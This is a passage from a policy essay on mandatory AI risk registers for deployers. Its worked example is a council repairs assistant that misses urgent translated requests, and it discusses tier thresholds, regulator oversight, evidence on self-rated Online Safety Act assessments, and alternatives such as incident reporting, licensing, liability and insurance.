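The column for the worst-affected group stops an average from hiding the people most at risk. But the "Translated" group also averages across languages, and most of its nine misses might come from one language. The council can't tell yet from 60 urgent requests in perhaps ten languages, but it could record the results by language and check again once it has several years of data.

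The supplier column would let someone find a common-cause failure across many councils. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list everything an AI system depends on, although some have proposed an "AI bill of materials", like a list of ingredients. The council should name the translation service as well as the model, because another council could use the same service with a different model and have the same problem.

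The council has to adopt the rule that determines the tier before it sees the results. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, points out that a deployer could choose a measure of loss or a margin that favours approval. It proposes declaring the measure and the decision rule in advance. A council that had already seen the 15% would have an incentive to decide that splitting requests by language was unnecessary.

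Vague wording is the main danger in the safeguard column. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 safeguards from 13 frameworks. They found that people use terms such as "red teaming" for quite different activities, and that only seven of the frameworks explicitly linked safeguards to risks. "Human review" is also vague, since it could mean an officer glancing at a bad translation. The entry therefore has to state who does what, and to which requests.

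Safety engineers also rank safeguards by how likely they are to keep working. In the ranking that Ziosi and colleagues describe, safer design comes first, then protective devices, then information for users, who may not follow it. For the council, a better translation service would be a safer design, having staff do the sorting would be a protective measure, and a notice telling tenants to phone would be information. The notice is the cheapest of the three, so a council short of money might be tempted to list only that.

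Somebody must also be responsible for the safeguard. In 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reviewed 104 risk assessments by online services, and 69 did not name the person responsible, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. Giving a job title may not be enough. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 75% for defining who owns each risk, although its framework specified only executive officers or their delegates. The head of housing repairs would be a good choice if they could pay for interpreters. If not, they could only send warnings, as Kensington and Chelsea's emergency planning manager did.

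A review trigger keeps an entry from going unchanged while the system gets worse. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) includes a specimen register that lists a "management trigger" next to each risk's control. The council's trigger of two misses in a month would rarely be a false alarm. If staff miss 1% of the 60 urgent translated requests a year, chance alone would set off the trigger in fewer than 2% of years. But the council would need to hear about the misses, so repair engineers should report any "routine" job that turns out to be dangerous.

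*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a register for AI agents, suggests that organisations could keep only risks supported by research or real cases. This would keep the register short but leave out new kinds of failure. The council could put those failures on the excluded list and give its reasons.

### Who sets the rules and checks the entries?

A deployer shouldn't set its own tier boundaries. If the council could raise the top boundary from 10% to 20%, it could move translated requests down to the high tier without helping any tenants. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator, not the airline or manufacturer, decides how often a catastrophic failure is acceptable.

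AI law mostly lacks such numbers. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and leaves regulators and standards bodies to work out acceptable levels. No calculation can settle whether tenants should put up with a miss rate of 2% or 5%, so a regulator would have to consult tenants as well as councils and defend its choice in public.

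The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* is one model. It places extra duties on online services that meet conditions set by ministers, based on user numbers and features, and a service can appeal against its category (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). User numbers are harder to dispute than a probability, but they are a crude guide to harm. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the first list included Uber Eats and Airbnb. It also included ChatGPT Search, so this kind of regulation already covers at least one AI product.

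A regulator could supply the first estimates. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), Ofcom must assess the risks itself, publish a register of them and prepare risk profiles for different kinds of service. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* recommends that companies consult the register, which draws on about four years of evidence. A similar body for AI could publish typical miss rates for each language, which councils could replace with their own test results. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with a database of past failures and suggests the most relevant ones, which might help a council think of a scenario it had missed.

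A regulator would also have to combine the registers, which would be easy only if every council used the same names for suppliers. Large online platforms in the EU already publish risk assessments and outside audits, which Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a library that lets an AI assistant search the reports across companies and years. A tool like this makes long documents much less work to read.

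Paid auditors could check that the safeguards exist, but they may not be independent of the company they audit. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the company chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and could sometimes block bad results. One proposed remedy is for a regulator to keep a list of auditors and rotate them.

For the repairs assistant, an inspector could run a simpler test by sending the council made-up urgent requests in other languages. If the council had quietly let the assistant sort them, and it missed 15% of urgent requests, 20 requests would expose at least one miss 96% of the time. One miss would be a good reason to visit, but it wouldn't prove that the council had broken the rule, because careful staff with a 1% miss rate would also miss at least one of the 20 about 18% of the time.

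Inspectors may also need internal data, and companies may resist. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). A regulator without the legal power to demand data would have had to accept what the companies chose to provide.

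The full entry should go to the regulator and a shorter one to the public. Littlewood and Miah report that the largest online services had to give Ofcom their complete assessments by October 2026 and publish summaries by November. The proposed German register that Peljto and colleagues used for their audit also separates public fields from internal ones. The deployer should have to explain to the regulator anything it leaves out of the public entry.

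### Will deployers rate themselves low?

British online services already rate their own risks under the Online Safety Act. They must assess how likely users are to meet illegal content or, for children, certain kinds of harmful content, and then adopt suitable safety measures. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) found "notable issues" in the 104 records the regulator received in the first year.

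No service rated itself high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, according to the trade body techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. The campaign group Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) reports that only one of 69 assessments of illegal content rated the risk of encouraging or assisting suicide as high. One major platform rated itself low risk for every harm it considered. The Foundation contrasts these ratings with a survey in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on six of the largest sites in the previous week.

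The survey combines six sites and several kinds of content, so it doesn't prove that any particular rating was wrong. But Ofcom found that services had often given too little evidence for low ratings. The law firm Katten's *New year, new risk assessment* reports that many records did not clearly show a separate assessment for each of the 17 kinds of priority illegal content. These services may have made the same mistake as a council that pools English and translated requests.

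Ofcom's intervention did change some assessments. *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that Ofcom told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and that all of them revised their assessments or supplied more information. The clearest case is Snapchat, whose owner, Snap, got a final chance to correct its assessment before a formal investigation, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025). Snap submitted a substantially different version in December 2025, and Ofcom says the company must now adopt a broad range of measures to match the risks it identified. This is good evidence that correcting a rating can lead to stronger duties when a regulator reads the assessment and can punish the company.

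The Molly Rose Foundation is more critical. Ofcom asked only five platforms to reconsider their ratings, and the Foundation argues that the regulator tacitly accepted the other platforms' ratings.

There is also little sign so far that children are safer. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an uncorrected transcript of a November hearing, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began. The revised assessments may not have had time to make much difference. But a regulator that counted only improved assessments would have missed the lack of change in children's exposure.

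A measured miss rate and a fixed boundary would leave the council less room to cheat than a choice between "low" and "high". It could still test the assistant on easy requests, but the inspector's made-up requests and the engineers' reports would help to expose that.

### Other objections

Small organisations could not afford to do all this, and many should not have to. A hairdresser whose chatbot books appointments would need no entry, because the duty would cover only systems that could seriously harm someone. Councils that use the same product could write a joint register and choose one lead assessor, as Local Resilience Forums do. If a full assessment takes 15 days, a hundred councils working separately would need 1,500 days. If a lead assessor spent 30 days on a more thorough assessment and each of the other councils spent two days checking it against local conditions, the total would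 be 228 days.

Those two days matter because a miss rate from an area where most translated requests are in Polish may be badly wrong for an area where most are in Bengali.

Deployers also can't see inside a supplier's model. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that tests based only on a system's outputs find fewer risks than tests with deeper access, so a council could easily overlook a rare or hidden fault. But it can count how often the assistant misses urgent requests without knowing why. To learn about other faults, it could require the supplier to share test results and announce changes. If the supplier refused, the council would have no estimate and would have to use the top tier, which would give it a good reason to buy from someone else.

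The objection that probabilities are guesses is fair for only some entries. The council measured its miss rate, but it can't measure the chance that the developer's model will stop working next year, and a precise figure would be misleading. For outages, the rule could ignore likelihood and require a fallback wherever a loss of service would put people in danger, which is close to Hallett's advice to give likelihood less weight. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. A rough estimate with a review date is a reasonable compromise.

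Honest entries could also help people sue. A tenant's lawyer could use an entry to show that the council knew about a 15% miss rate, so the council's own lawyers might advise it not to test by language. The rule that puts untested groups in the top tier would discourage this. Parliament could also stop courts from treating an entry as an admission of fault, as long as the required safeguard was in place when the harm occurred. Without that condition, a council could protect itself by recording a danger and doing nothing about it.

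Publishing this entry would help an attacker very little. A tenant might learn to exaggerate, but knowing the exact words that make the assistant mark a request as urgent would help much more, and the council can keep those private. Other systems, such as a bank's fraud detector, need more secrecy.

Models change faster than most registers are updated. Online services must update their assessments before any significant change to their design. The council could follow the same rule by running its 400 old urgent requests through each new version before switching. An automated test should take little staff time. The supplier should not see the requests, or it could tune the assistant to pass. The council should also keep every old version of the entry with its date, as the German proposal recommends, so that an inspector can see what the council knew and when.

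### Alternatives to a register

A government could instead make deployers report incidents, require them to get a licence before using AI, or rely on liability and insurance. The table compares how each might handle the translated repair requests.

| Approach | When it works | Would it find the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Before harm | Yes, if the council tests by language |
| Compulsory incident reporting | After harm or a near miss | Only if someone connects late repairs with the assistant |
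| Licensing | Before use | Only if the licensing test includes translated requests |
| Liability | Mostly after harm | Only if an injured tenant can prove the cause |
| Insurance | Before and after harm | Perhaps, if the insurer demands a test |

Incident reporting is good at finding harm that nobody predicted, and any register is seriously weak at this. But nine misses spread over a year would look like nine slow repairs, and tenants would probably complain about the delay without knowing that software had caused it. Existing AI incident databases are mostly voluntary, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may contain the most publicized events instead of the most likely or most serious ones. Compulsory reports would be more useful, especially if a regulator could group them by supplier.

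A licence gives the regulator the most power, because the deployer can't start without permission. That makes sense where a single failure could kill many people, and new top-tier chemical sites already face something similar. Licensing thousands of ordinary uses would be slow and expensive. Licensing the model once would be cheaper, but the regulator might never test it with this council's translation service.

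Liability needs no forms or inspectors, and it works well when one large harm has an obvious cause, but it works badly when few victims know what happened. Suppose one miss in ten causes harm worth £20,000, and one in ten of the tenants harmed sues successfully. Sorting the translated requests by hand would cost the council £15,000 and prevent 8.4 misses, and therefore £16,800 of harm. But it would save the council only £1,680 in compensation, so a council that considered only its own costs would not do it.

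An insurer could demand separate tests for each language before covering the council, and it might be stricter than a regulator with no money at stake. But it would have little reason to demand them if successful claims were rare. It would also worry about councils sharing a model, because a hundred of them could claim in the same week. It might then refuse to cover that risk, or charge so much that councils went without.

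Registers and incident reports would probably work best together, since a regulator could use the registers to find who else is exposed to a reported problem. For example, an engineer who found a gas leak behind a "routine" request would report it. That report would trigger a review of the register entry, and the regulator could warn every other council whose register named the same translation service.
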